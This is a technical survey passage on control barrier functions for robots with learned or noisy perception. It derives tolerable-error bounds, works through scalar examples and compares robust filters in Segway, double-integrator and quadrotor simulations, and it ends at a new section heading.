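Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) address feasibility in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*. They object that the 2021 method ignores how an error in the present state affects the predictions. The objection is only partly fair, because the Lipschitz constants of the predicted quantities do limit that effect. But the 2021 predictions assume that the backup controller knows the true state, whereas it too would have to use an estimate if it took over.

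Their state estimate comes from an observer, which simulates the plant as it runs and keeps correcting the simulation with new measurements. An observer can work out speed from a series of positions, so a single reading no longer has to determine the whole state. The measurement noise may vary over time but must stay within a known bound. The method also requires a bound on the observer's error, which may shrink as measurements accumulate.

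The filter starts from the current estimate and predicts where the backup controller would take it over the next T seconds, without further corrections. The true state starts somewhere within the error bound and may drift away from this prediction. Van Wijk and colleagues therefore surround the predicted path with a tube that is certain to contain the true path. After τ seconds its radius is at most

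(current error bound) × e^((L_f + L_g ū)τ)

where L_f and L_g are here the Lipschitz constants of f and g, and ū is the largest input the backup controller uses. The whole tube must lie in the safe set, and its end must lie in the backup set.

For a linear plant they derive a much narrower tube. In one of their simulations, a mass moves along a line and must stay within 2 units of the origin. The initial error bound is 0.2 and T is 2 s. The general formula gives a final radius of about 1.5, which would fill most of the safe set, while the formula for linear plants gives about 0.48.

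If the estimate starts inside the set that these conditions define, the backup controller can keep the true state safe forever without exceeding the input limits. This requires the observer's error to stay bounded in the backup set and the backup controller to hold the plant there despite such errors. The optimising filter may still fail to find an input, in which case the controller switches to the backup. A second version allows for the observer's corrections during the manoeuvre. Its margin is made of two tubes and is generally wider than the first version's, but it can be smaller if the backup controller makes nearby paths converge.

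In the simulation with the moving mass, the sensor measured only position, with noise of up to 0.02, and the filter kept the true state safe without exceeding the input limits. For simplicity, the simulated filter left out one term of the theoretical condition, so the run does not test the theorem exactly. In the other simulation, a spacecraft had to keep its rotation below 0.1 rad/s. The new filter kept it within this limit, but an ordinary backup filter did not. The researchers assumed the observer's error bound for the spacecraft instead of deriving it. Neither simulation used a camera or a trained network.

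A network that estimates position could replace the sensor in the first simulation, and its perception error would then replace the sensor noise. The network would have to meet an error requirement only for position, so it would not need to estimate speed from an image. With the observer settings from that simulation, position errors of at most 0.02 lead to a long-run bound of about 0.04 on the combined error in position and speed, so the filter would have to tolerate an error about twice as large as the network's.

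## The largest error a barrier function admits

The filter described so far uses a given error bound ε. Dean and colleagues turn this bound into a requirement on a network by solving the MR-CBF condition for ε. The resulting limit varies with the state and depends only on the plant, the barrier function h and the function α.

### Solving the condition for the error

At an estimate x̂, the MR-CBF condition requires some input u with

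L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) > ε(L_Lfh + L_αh + L_Lgh‖u‖)

In the best direction, an input of size s adds ‖L_g h(x̂)‖s to the left-hand side, so it is sufficient if

ε < [L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂)) + ‖L_g h(x̂)‖s] / [L_Lfh + L_αh + L_Lgh s]

As s grows, this fraction never changes direction: it keeps rising or keeps falling. Its largest value lies at one extreme, either at s = 0 or as s goes to infinity, so a suitable input exists exactly when

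ε < max{ ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ / L_Lgh , (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (L_Lfh + L_αh) }

The ratio ‖L_g h‖/L_Lgh is the large-input limit. If the error is below this limit, a strong enough input always satisfies the condition. The ratio is the input's effect on h divided by the rate at which that effect changes from state to state. The other ratio is the zero-input limit, which applies when the drift and the allowance α(h) must cover the whole error margin with no input.

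For the first cart, L_g h is −1 everywhere, so L_Lgh is zero and the large-input limit is infinite. This agrees with the earlier finding that a wall on one side sets no limit on the tolerable error.

The formula also shows how a system can have a CBF but no MR-CBF. Where L_g h = 0, a CBF only requires L_f h + α(h) to be positive, while an MR-CBF requires it to exceed ε(L_Lfh + L_αh).

### The factor of 2

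This version of the limit is awkward as a requirement on a network because it depends on the estimate, which isn't available until the network has been built. An engineer would rather have a limit for each true state, because they can check it by testing the network at a known position.

Moving from x̂ to x costs a factor of 2. L_g h can differ between the two states by at most L_Lgh ε, so

‖L_g h(x̂)‖ ≥ ‖L_g h(x)‖ − L_Lgh ε

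If ‖L_g h(x)‖ is more than 2L_Lgh ε, then ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ is still more than L_Lgh ε, as the large-input limit requires. One L_Lgh ε covers the distance between the true state and the estimate, and the other is the margin that the filter subtracts anyway. The same argument works for the zero-input limit. Dean and colleagues conclude that h is an MR-CBF if, at every x in the safe set, the error bound is below

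ε̄(x) = max{ ‖L_g h(x)‖ / (2L_Lgh) , (L_f h(x) + α(h(x))) / (2(L_Lfh + L_αh)) }

The filter cannot evaluate ε̄(x) while it runs because the true state x is unknown. It needs an error bound it can compute from the sensor reading, and the simplest is a constant below the smallest value of ε̄. An engineer who uses a constant can avoid the factor of 2 by checking the estimate-based formula at every estimate that could occur. The factor matters when the bound varies with the state, because the bound at x must then hold for every estimate that x could produce.

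### A worked example

Take again the system x' = x + u, which must stay between −1 and 1, and h = 1 − x², but now with α(r) = 2r. The three terms are

L_f h = −2x², L_g h = −2x, α(h) = 2 − 2x²

On the safe set, the slopes of L_f h and α(h) reach 4 in size and the slope of L_g h is always 2 in size. This gives

ε̄(x) = max{ |x|/2 , (2 − 4x²)/16 }

The limit is 0.125 at the centre, falls to about 0.112 near |x| = 0.22, where the two expressions are equal, and then rises to 0.5 at the edges. With the estimate-based formula, the smallest value is about 0.22, so a filter with a constant bound could use any ε below that.

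The network has to be most accurate near the centre, even though the system is furthest from danger there. One cause is that h is flat at its peak, so the input has little effect on it. An error can also make it unclear which direction is safe, as it did for the cart near its charging post. The large-input limit therefore shrinks to zero at the centre. At the edge, the input has a strong effect on h and it is clear which way to push.

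The zero-input limit does not make up for this, even though the safety condition has plenty of slack at the centre, where L_f h + α(h) is 2. The formula uses the same Lipschitz constants everywhere, and they come from the edges, where the terms are steepest. At x = 0, an error of 0.112 changes L_f h + α(h) by about 0.05, but the filter subtracts 0.9 to cover it. The method therefore makes the limit at the centre stricter than necessary. The exact requirement, that one input be safe for every possible state, can be met in this example with errors of up to about 0.71.

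The designer can relax the requirement somewhat by choosing a steeper α, which raises the smallest value of ε̄, but never above about 0.207. With α(r) = r, the smallest value is 0.077 instead of 0.112.

Constants computed only over the safe set can be too small when the estimate lies outside it, as with the cart on the slope. They are sufficient here because L_g h has the same slope everywhere and the other two terms are lower outside the safe set than anywhere inside it. An estimate outside the set therefore only makes the filter more cautious.

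In other systems, the strictest demand falls at the edge. The one-dimensional system that Nanayakkara and colleagues started at 1.3 in their 2025 paper is

x' = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u

The factor 1 − x² removes the input's effect at |x| = 1, where only a weak inward drift keeps the state safe. With h = 1 − x² and α(r) = r, ε̄ is about 0.089 at the centre and 0.018 at the edges. Before collecting any images, a designer can look for places where ε̄ is likely to be small by finding where L_g h is small and the drift pushes the state only weakly inward.

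### When the input has limits

The large-input limit assumes that the machine can apply as large an input as necessary. The proof by Dean and colleagues relies on this assumption when it states that, if ε is below the limit, the size of the input "can be chosen arbitrarily large".

In the example, the estimate-based formula admits any error below 1 at x̂ = 1. The inward input that the MR-CBF condition demands there is at least (1 + 4ε)/(1 − ε), which grows quickly:

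| Error bound ε | Input needed at x̂ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.26 |
| 0.091 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 46 |

Suppose the actuator can deliver at most 1.5, which is 50% more than the system needs at the edge when the state is known exactly. At x̂ = 1 with full inward input, L_f h contributes −2, the input contributes 3 and α(h) contributes 0, for a total of 1. The filter subtracts ε(4 + 4 + 2 × 1.5) = 11ε from this, so the condition allows an error of at most 1/11, or about 0.09, compared with 1 for an unlimited input.

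The fraction from the derivation covers this case in general. With inputs up to size ū, its largest value is at s = 0 or s = ū, so ū replaces infinity. For the example with ū = 1.5, the limit at an estimate x̂ becomes

max{ (2 − 4x̂²)/8 , (2 − 4x̂² + 3|x̂|)/11 }

Between −1 and 1, this is smallest at the edges, so the actuator limit has moved the strictest requirement from near the centre to the boundary. Estimates can also lie slightly beyond the boundary, where the filter requires an even stronger push. Covering those estimates reduces the admissible constant bound to about 0.06. A network that just met the earlier requirement of 0.112 could leave this filter with no input that satisfies its condition.

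A steeper α relaxes the demand near the centre but also increases L_αh. At the edge, α(h) is zero however steep α is, so a steeper α only reduces the tolerable error there. At x̂ = 1 with the same actuator, α(r) = r would allow an error of 1/9 instead of 1/11.

Van Wijk and colleagues similarly object that robust barrier methods in general presuppose a CBF for which a safe input always exists, and that such a function is hard to find under input limits even when the state is known exactly. The alternative filter in the 2025 paper by Nanayakkara and colleagues also needs unlimited inputs to guarantee that every CBF will work. For machines with input limits, they suggest starting with small safety terms and increasing them until the filter is robust enough or reaches those limits.

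### How much training data the limit requires

Since ε̄(x) varies, the network can be less accurate in some places than in others, and Dean and colleagues use this to decide where to collect training data. They assume that the error at x depends on how many training images come from nearby states. If N(x) is the number taken within a distance γ of x, the assumed bound is

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√N(x)

The term Lγ accounts for the slightly different states shown in neighbouring images, where the constant L is the error this adds per unit of distance. The other term comes from noise in the training labels, which may be large if a cheap sensor supplies them. This term shrinks as more labels are averaged. Dean and colleagues motivate the bound with a known result for a simple regression method that averages the labels of similar images.

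The bound is below ε̄(x) if

N(x) > σ² / (ε̄(x) − Lγ)²

For the scalar example with unlimited input, let σ = 0.5 and Lγ = 0.05. The required numbers are:

| Distance of the state from zero | ε̄ | Training samples needed within γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 45 |
| 0.22 | 0.112 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

If L = 1, so that γ = 0.05, sampling the whole safe set as densely as the strictest point requires would take roughly 1,300 labelled images. Sampling each region only as densely as that region requires would take around 400.

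This plan would work poorly for the system with the weaker actuator. At the edge, that system can tolerate an error of only about 0.06, so it needs nearly 1,900 samples there instead of 2. An engineer who ignored the input limit would collect most of the data near the centre and almost none at the edge.

The required number of samples rises steeply as Lγ approaches ε̄(x). At the strictest point, increasing Lγ from 0.05 to 0.1 raises it from 65 to about 1,600. Once Lγ exceeds ε̄(x), no number of samples is enough, because averaging more labels reduces only the noise. The published condition omits the requirement that Lγ be less than ε̄(x). Because it squares the difference between them, it still gives a finite number when Lγ is larger. With Lγ = 0.12, it would give about 4,300 samples at the strictest point, but the error bound would then be about 0.128, still above the limit of 0.112. The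 remedy is to reduce γ by collecting images closer together.

### The simulated Segway with learned vision

Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway whose pitch angle θ had to stay within c of its balanced value θ*. Torque changes the pitch only through the pitch rate θ', so they used two barrier functions that include the rate:

h₁ = −θ' + k(c − (θ − θ*))
h₂ = θ' + k(c + (θ − θ*))

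where k is a positive constant. When h₁ ≥ 0, the pitch can approach its upper limit no faster than k times the remaining angle, and h₂ does the same for the lower limit.

A torque that raises h₁ lowers h₂ by the same amount, so a large enough torque in either direction violates one of the two conditions. The formula for ε̄(x) therefore does not apply directly here. In an appendix, Dean and colleagues derive a separate limit for two opposed barriers that share one input.

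Let d₁ and d₂ be the values of L_f h + α(h) for the two barriers, and suppose d₁ is the smaller. Let a be the effect of the torque on h₁, b the Lipschitz constant of that effect, and K the sum L_Lfh + L_αh. The torque has to be large enough to make up the shortfall in the condition for h₁, but small enough to leave the condition for h₂ intact:

|u|(|a| − bε) ≥ Kε − d₁
|u|(|a| + bε) ≤ d₂ − Kε

A torque that satisfies both exists if

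ε ≤ |a|(d₁ + d₂) / (2K|a| + b(d₂ − d₁))

If d₁/K is larger than this, the limit is d₁/K instead, because the Segway needs no torque up to that error. The tolerable error never exceeds (d₁ + d₂)/(2K), the average slack of the two conditions divided by K, however strongly the torque acts. As before, the limit is half as large when stated at the true state.

The final formula in the appendix does not match its derivation, because it combines the terms for the two directions of torque the wrong way round. With |a| = b = K = 1, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1, the printed formula allows errors up to 1, but the two inequalities have a solution only up to 1/3. The mistake matters most near the pitch limits, where d₁ and d₂ differ most. Dean and colleagues shade their plot of the safe set by the largest allowed error. If they computed the shading from the printed formula, it overstates the allowed error near the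 pitch limits.

Two barriers can still tolerate more error than one. In the scalar example, replacing h = 1 − x² with the pair 1 − x and 1 + x, again with α(r) = 2r, gives K = 3, b = 0 and d₁ + d₂ = 4. The error limit is then 2/3 at every estimate, about three times the 0.22 allowed by the single curved barrier. The limit is larger because the new barriers are linear, so their slopes don't change with the state. This result assumes the input is strong enough to satisfy both barrier conditions.

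The learned vision model estimated the Segway's position and pitch from images taken by a fixed virtual camera. It used kernel ridge regression, which predicts a value for a new image as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. The 800 training images covered a grid of positions and pitch angles. Their labels came from a simulated motion sensor with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.

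Starting from the same state with this model, the run with the ordinary filter was unsafe and the run with the robust filter at ε = 0.2 was safe. The robust filter thus prevented a failure caused by a real image-based estimate. A test with an artificial constant offset could not have shown this.

The run doesn't test the formula for the largest tolerable error. A test would increase the error towards the computed limit, at many starting states, and check whether the filter still finds a safe input below that limit. Dean and colleagues show trajectories from one starting state and argue that the safe set is invariant because the model's errors stayed below the computed limit. But whether the filter can find a safe input depends on the error bound it assumes, 0.2, not on the actual error. Their argument holds only if the actual error is at most 0.2 and 0.2 is below the limit throughout the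 safe set.

In the robust run, the first comparison failed narrowly, with a largest error of 0.201, and larger errors are likely elsewhere. With Gaussian noise of 0.1, about 36 of the 800 pitch labels should be wrong by more than 0.2. The model settings with the lowest average error included a smoothing penalty of zero, which lets kernel ridge regression fit its training labels almost exactly, including the wrong ones. The appendix reports errors on a validation set, but these are weak evidence of the errors on the images in between.

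The Lipschitz constants are another weakness because they came from a grid around the Segway's balanced position, and an incomplete sample can't provide an upper bound, as *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) confirms. If a constant is too small, the filter subtracts too little and the computed limit on the error is too high. In the scalar example, a grid with a spacing of 0.5 gives slopes of 3 instead of 4 for L_f h and α(h), which raises the smallest value of ε̄ from 0.112 to 0.140. An engineer would then accept a network with errors of 0.13, which are too large under the correct formula.

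The choice of model also limits what we can conclude from the test about neural networks. Yun and Azizan note that earlier checks of these error bounds used kernel ridge regression or constant offsets rather than deep networks, which can fail badly on unfamiliar images. The 2021 hardware test by Cosner and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, since its position estimates came from the camera's built-in software. Kernel ridge regression can also fail on unfamiliar images. If an image resembles none of the 800 training images, its similarities to them are all close to zero. In the standard version of the method, the estimated pitch is then close to zero too, even if the Segway is about to fall over.

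## How tight the computed bound is

In the scalar example x' = x + u, the state must stay between −1 and 1. A suitable controller can keep it there despite any perception error below 1, but the formula of Dean and colleagues allows errors only up to 0.112. An engineer who relies on the formula would therefore demand a network almost nine times as accurate as safety requires. Other methods close much of this gap, but they usually need more computation or give a weaker guarantee.

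### The exact tolerance of the scalar example

A memoryless controller computes its input from the current estimate alone. The state can leave the safe set only through an edge, so the controller is safe if the state never moves outward there. At x = 1 the drift is 1, so the input must be −1 or lower. With an error bound d, the estimate at this edge can be anything from 1 − d to 1 + d, and the input must be −1 or lower for every estimate in that range. At x = −1, the input must be 1 or higher for every estimate from −1 − d to −1 + d.

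If d is below 1, the two ranges of estimates don't overlap, and the controller u = −x̂/(1 − d) meets both requirements. For d = 0.9, this is u = −10x̂. The designer can limit the input to between −1 and 1 without losing safety, so the controller needs no stronger actuator than it would with perfect measurements.

At d = 1, the state could be at either edge when the estimate is 0, so no memoryless controller works, and adding memory doesn't help. Suppose the estimate is always 0, which errors of up to 1 allow as long as the state is safe. The controller then applies the same inputs whether the state started at 1 or at −1. After time t, these two possible states are 2e^t apart, so they cannot both stay in an interval of length 2.

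A barrier condition asks for more than safety at the edges. With h = 1 − x² and α(r) = 2r as before, the exact requirement is that one input satisfies

2 − 4x² − 2xu ≥ 0 for every x from x̂ − d to x̂ + d

For a fixed u, the left-hand side is a downward-opening parabola in x, so only the two ends of the interval matter. If both ends lie on the same side of zero, a strong enough push towards zero satisfies the condition. Otherwise call the ends p and −q, with p and q positive. The condition becomes

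2q − 1/q ≤ u ≤ 1/p − 2p

Such an input exists if 2(p + q) ≤ 1/p + 1/q, which simplifies to pq ≤ 1/2. Since pq = d² − x̂², this condition is strictest at x̂ = 0, where it requires d ≤ 1/√2, or about 0.707.

The limit is 0.707 rather than 1 because the barrier condition also restricts how fast the state may approach an edge from further inside. A steeper α loosens this restriction and brings the limit closer to 1. With α(r) = mr, the limit is √(m/(m + 2)), which is 0.91 for m = 10 and 0.99 for m = 100. A steeper α hardly improves the limit from the Lipschitz formula, which no choice of m raises above 0.207.

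The exact requirement can also be met with a weaker actuator. If the filter ignores possible states outside the safe set, inputs of size 1 are enough for every error up to 0.707. With the same actuator, the MR-CBF condition cannot be met at x̂ = 1 for any nonzero error, because full inward input only just cancels the drift term there and leaves nothing for the margin.

### Where the Lipschitz formula loses accuracy

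The first loss is the factor of 2 for stating the limit at the true state. Without it, the formula admits 0.22.

The next loss comes from the global Lipschitz constants, which reflect the steep edges of the safe set even when the estimate is near the centre. The designer can instead recompute the constants for each interval of possible states. For a positive estimate, L_Lfh + L_αh then equals 8(x̂ + ε). The condition is strictest at x̂ = ε, the largest estimate at which the direction of a safe push is still unclear. Zero input has to suffice there, which requires 2 − 4ε² ≥ 16ε², so the limit on ε rises to about 0.32.

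A filter could use the exact smallest value of each term instead of slopes. The drift and α terms together are at least 2 − 4(x̂ + ε)². At x̂ = ε this is 2 − 16ε², which stays positive up to ε = 0.35. The improvement is small because the calculation still treats the terms separately. At x̂ = ε, the possible states run from 0 to 2ε. The drift term is worst at 2ε and an inward push is least effective at 0, so no single state has both problems. Evaluating the terms together at each state doubles the limit.

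| Analysis of the scalar example | Errors admitted |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz formula, stated at the true state | up to 0.112 |
| Lipschitz formula, stated at the estimate | up to 0.22 |
| Local Lipschitz constants | up to 0.32 |
| Exact range of each term, taken separately | up to 0.35 |
| Exact barrier condition over all possible states | up to 0.707 |
| Safety alone, with the best controller | any below 1 |

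*Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) applied local constants to a simulated robot that had to drive through narrow gaps. The method divides the floor into cells, samples pairs of points in each cell and records the slopes between them. While driving, the filter uses the largest values from the cells the robot could reach within two control steps. It also replaces the single error bound with one that shrinks near position beacons.

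With global constants and a global error bound, an MR-CBF filter needed gaps 0.97 m wider than the robot's diagonal of 1.41 m. Using a local error bound reduced this margin to 0.45 m, and adding local constants reduced it to 0.34 m, a total reduction of 65%. Most of the reduction came from the local error bound, which reflects where the estimate is good. In a second, cluttered environment, the total reduction was 68.5%. Only the robot with both changes reached its goal.

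That contribution is smaller partly because the guarantee is weaker. When the robot stalls near a gap, a supervisor discards the steepest sampled slopes and lowers the speed limit. The worst-case guarantee applies only if the supervisor discards no slopes, and even then the sampled pairs may miss the steepest stretch of a cell. The error bound is also statistical. According to van Dolderen, it covers 99.7% of errors, so at 50 estimates per second, one would exceed it about every seven seconds.

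### Tightening the condition at the estimate

Rober and colleagues divide robust filters into two families. Point-based filters evaluate the safety condition at the estimated state and subtract a margin, as the MR-CBF does. Set-based filters search for one input that satisfies the condition at every possible state.

The robust CBF (R-CBF) in the 2025 paper by Nanayakkara and colleagues is point-based, but its margin contains no error bound:

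L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁‖L_g h(x̂)‖ + γ₂‖L_g h(x̂)‖²

The designer chooses the positive numbers γ₁ and γ₂. If the controller has Lipschitz constant L_k, an estimation error of size δ changes its input by at most L_kδ. This can lower h' by at most L_kδ‖L_g h‖, which the first term on the right covers if

δ ≤ γ₁/L_k

The original safe set stays invariant up to this threshold. Beyond it, only a larger set stays invariant, and a larger γ₂ limits how far that set extends past the original.

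A larger γ₁ doesn't always raise the threshold, because it can also make the controller steeper. In the scalar example, with a desired input of zero and without γ₂, the filter pushes inward for positive estimates with strength γ₁ + 2x̂ − 1/x̂ whenever this is positive. The push is steepest where it starts to act, and as γ₁ grows, that point moves towards the centre and the slope there increases. The loop's actual tolerance is the largest error for which the push at x = 1 is still at least 1 under the most misleading estimate.

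| γ₁ | Guaranteed threshold γ₁/L_k | Actual tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.89 |

The guarantee gets worse beyond γ₁ = 2 even though the controller keeps getting safer. The slope that lowers the threshold occurs near the centre, where a wrong input does no harm, but it still affects the bound because L_k is a single constant for the whole controller.

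*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara et al., 2025) therefore tunes the two numbers, γ₁ and γ₂, as the robot moves. Its filter, the R-CBF-QP, samples states within the error bound of the current estimate and computes the input it would choose at each. Let σ be the largest difference between these inputs and the input at the estimate itself. The filter then searches for the γ₁ and γ₂ that minimise max(σ − γ₁, 0)/(2γ₂), which measures how far the guaranteed set extends beyond the original one. This replaces a global constant with the controller's sensitivity near the current estimate.

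The adaptive R-CBF, unlike the original, needs an error bound to choose its parameters. It also relies on samples, which can miss the state where the input changes most. If no choice of parameters reduces the measure to zero, only the larger set is safe.

### Filters that check the whole set

A set-based filter must satisfy one constraint for each possible state, and there are infinitely many possible states. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reduces these constraints to a finite number without making the requirement stricter.

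For a system with one input u, each possible state x gives a pair of numbers, a = L_g h(x) and b = L_f h(x) + α(h(x)). The input must satisfy au + b ≥ 0 for every pair. If u satisfies this inequality at two pairs, it also does so at every point on the line segment between them, because au + b is linear in a and b. The filter can therefore replace the set of pairs with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, without changing which inputs are safe.

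In the scalar example, the pairs lie on the parabola b = 2 − a². For an estimate of 0, the hull is the region between the parabola and a horizontal line at height 2 − 4d². Tan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited input, a safe input exists if the hull contains no point with a = 0 and b ≤ 0. This requires 2 − 4d² > 0, so d must be below 0.707, the same limit as before.

Next, suppose the hull is a polygon, described by linear inequalities Cη ≤ w for the pair η = (a, b). The filter needs the smallest value of au + b on the polygon to be at least zero. Take any list λ of non-negative weights, one per inequality, with Cᵀλ = −(u, 1). For every η in the polygon,

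au + b = −λᵀCη ≥ −λᵀw

so each such λ gives a lower bound on the smallest value. The duality theorem for linear programs adds that the best of these bounds is exact. The filter can therefore search for u and λ together and require −λᵀw ≥ 0. All of these constraints are linear, so the problem is again a quadratic program, only with more unknowns. For several inputs the polygon becomes a higher-dimensional polytope and the argument stays the same. If the hull is an ellipsoid, a similar step leads to a semidefinite program, a convex problem with constraints on matrices.

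Whether a filter finds an input can depend on keeping each pair of a and b values together. Tan and colleagues return to the system x' = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u, with an estimate of 1 and an error of up to 0.05. The input has no effect at the estimate, and the MR-CBF condition has no solution. A filter that uses the separate ranges of a and b also finds no input. But u = 2 satisfies the ordinary CBF condition at every state within the error bound.

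They also simulated a double integrator, a mass whose acceleration is the input, with errors of up to δ in both position and speed. Its true hull is not a polygon, so the filter enclosed it with 16 straight lines. From ten starting states, this filter kept the system safe at every error level tested. The MR-CBF condition became infeasible above δ = 0.1, and an ordinary CBF filter failed at every positive δ tested.

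In a Segway simulation, the filter again kept the machine safe at all tested levels of an artificial error that always made it look safer than it was. For this simulation, the researchers fitted an ellipsoid around the pairs from 1,000 sampled states. A pair from an unsampled state could lie outside the ellipsoid, so this version has the same weakness as Lipschitz constants taken from a grid. The method also does not ensure that a safe input will still exist at the next step, which Tan and colleagues leave as an open problem.

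### Keeping the direction, checking the drift

Obstacles can make set-based filters too cautious. A robot heading straight for a post may not know whether the post's centre is slightly to its left or to its right, and the safe direction to steer differs between the two cases. An input that is safe in both is mostly braking, so the robot slows down or stops in front of the post even though it could go round either side.

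The drift-measurement-robust CBF (DMR-CBF) of Rober and colleagues avoids this indecision. It takes the worst drift over the set X of possible states, but evaluates the effect of the input only at the estimate:

min over s in X of [L_f h(s) + α(h(s))] + L_g h(x̂)u ≥ 0

The robot thus commits to the side that the estimate suggests. The true effect of the input, L_g h(x)u, may be lower than L_g h(x̂)u, and the condition contains no margin for this. Rober and colleagues add a check after the filter has chosen its input. They compute the largest possible shortfall,

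G(u) = L_g h(x̂)u − min over s in X of L_g h(s)u

If the left-hand side of the DMR condition is at least G(u), the input is safe for every possible state.

This certificate takes little compute. It can confirm steps at which the filter left the desired input alone, but hardly any at which the filter intervened, which is where it matters most. A filter changes the desired input as little as possible, so whenever the DMR condition forces a change, the condition's left-hand side is exactly zero. The certificate then holds only if G(u) is also zero, meaning that no possible state makes the input less effective than the estimate suggests. This will rarely be true near an obstacle.

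An input can be safe even when its certificate fails. In the scalar example, when the true state is 1 and the estimate is 1 − d, the DMR condition requires an inward push of at least 1/(1 − d), which is more than the push of 1 needed for safety. The filter keeps the state safe for errors up to 0.707. Beyond that, its condition has no solution at x̂ = 0. Tightening the condition so that the certificate always held would reduce the tolerable error to 0.35, the limit for separate ranges.

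The neural measurement-robust CBF (NMR-CBF) replaces the search for the worst drift with a small network that takes the estimate and the error bound and outputs a non-negative margin for the CBF condition. The researchers first train the network to imitate the DMR margin. They then simulate whole runs and adjust it to reduce a sum of penalties for unsafe states, departures from the desired input and large margins. This can shrink the margin wherever the simulated runs stay safe with a smaller one. No proof guarantees that the margin stays large enough, and it may be too small in situations unlike the training runs.

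Rober and colleagues compared the filters on a planar double integrator that had to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m. They ran 1,000 starting states for each filter and error level, with position errors of up to 0.5 m and speed errors of up to half the position error value. The DMR and NMR filters had no collisions at any level. The R-CBF-QP filter had none with position errors up to 0.2 m, but it had collisions from 0.3 m, and their number increased with the error. The duality filter of Tan and colleagues took much longer to reach the goal and sometimes exceeded the 20-second time limit.

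The same comparison on a quadrotor with 12 state variables gave these results at an error level of 0.3:

| Filter | Unsafe runs | Timeouts | Mean time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| R-CBF-QP | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
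| Duality filter | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The duality filter was as safe as the two new filters in this comparison and took only slightly longer to reach the goal. Its main drawback is computing time, which would limit it to about 22 steps per second on the computer used. The comparison did not include the MR-CBF itself.

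These runs do not measure a tolerable error in the strict sense. At least for the double integrator, each run used one constant random error rather than the worst error signal within the bound. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs suggest a collision rate below about 0.3% for the kind of error simulated.

The researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm to the Unitree Go2's own drift, which already made the robot underestimate the distance travelled by up to 18%. The ordinary filter collided in three of ten trials and the NMR filter in none. They had set the error bound to cover both the added error and the growing drift, so the perception premise held by design. Ten trials is also a small sample, since a filter that collided once in ten runs on average would still finish ten trials without a collision about a third of the time.

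### Verifying the finished loop

A controller may tolerate far more error than its barrier-function safety proof covers. In the scalar example with ε = 0.2 and an outward desired input, the MR-CBF filter pushes inward with strength (4x̂² − 0.4)/(2x̂ − 0.4) once x̂ exceeds about 0.32. This strength is at least 1 whenever x̂ is at least 0.5, so at the edge x = 1 the filter pushes hard enough as long as the estimate is no more than 0.5 too low. The closed loop therefore tolerates an error of 0.5, although the proof covers only 0.2, and the larger number could serve as the requirement on the network.

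In one dimension it is enough to check two edges. Lin and colleagues treat larger systems with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the worst outcome from every starting state. Their method begins with a function l(x) that is positive at safe states, such as 10 m minus the taxiing aircraft's distance from the centreline. Let V(x, t) be the lowest value of l that the worst errors can force between time t and the end of the period. At the end, V equals l. The computation then works backwards in small steps:

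V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the minimum over errors e of V(x_e, t + Δt)

where x_e is the state that the system reaches after Δt if the controller acts on x + e. A disturbance such as wind adds a second quantity to minimise over. As Δt shrinks, this rule becomes a partial differential equation, which standard software solves on a grid of states. The starting states with V > 0 are safe for the given error bound.

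To find the tolerable error, the engineer repeats the computation with different bounds. A larger bound only adds possible errors, so V never rises as the bound grows, and the engineer can find the limit by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. One computation for the aircraft took at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor, with about a million grid points. Ten halvings would take about 20 seconds and shrink the range to about a thousandth of its initial width. The result applies to one controller, one time horizon and the chosen starting states, and it includes numerical error from the grid.

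The minimum over errors is easy to compute when the controller is a simple formula. For a neural network controller, Lin and colleagues use a verification tool to bound the control inputs the network could produce for estimates near x, then take the worst case over all inputs within those bounds. The computed tolerable error can therefore be smaller than the true value, but never larger.

In a test on a rover with a neural network controller, the grid method gave a tighter bound than NNV 2.0, a tool that encloses all reachable states in simple geometric shapes and moves the shapes forward in time. NNV's unsafe region was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's over half a second and 3.2 times as large over 2.5 seconds, because the enclosures add some excess at every step. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took under half a minute on one graphics processor.

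The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points, and each further variable multiplies that number by 100. The quadrotor's 12 variables would need 10²⁴ points, far more than any computer can store. Rober and colleagues therefore left GUARDIAN, their filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, out of the quadrotor comparison. Lin and colleagues suggest learned approximations of V for larger systems, but an engineer would then have to bound the error of a second network.

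Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can also design controllers, but the standard version assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin and colleagues therefore verify existing controllers and improve them by trying different parameter values. A controller outside the family they searched might tolerate more perception error than the best one they found.

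## Perception error that grows away from the training data

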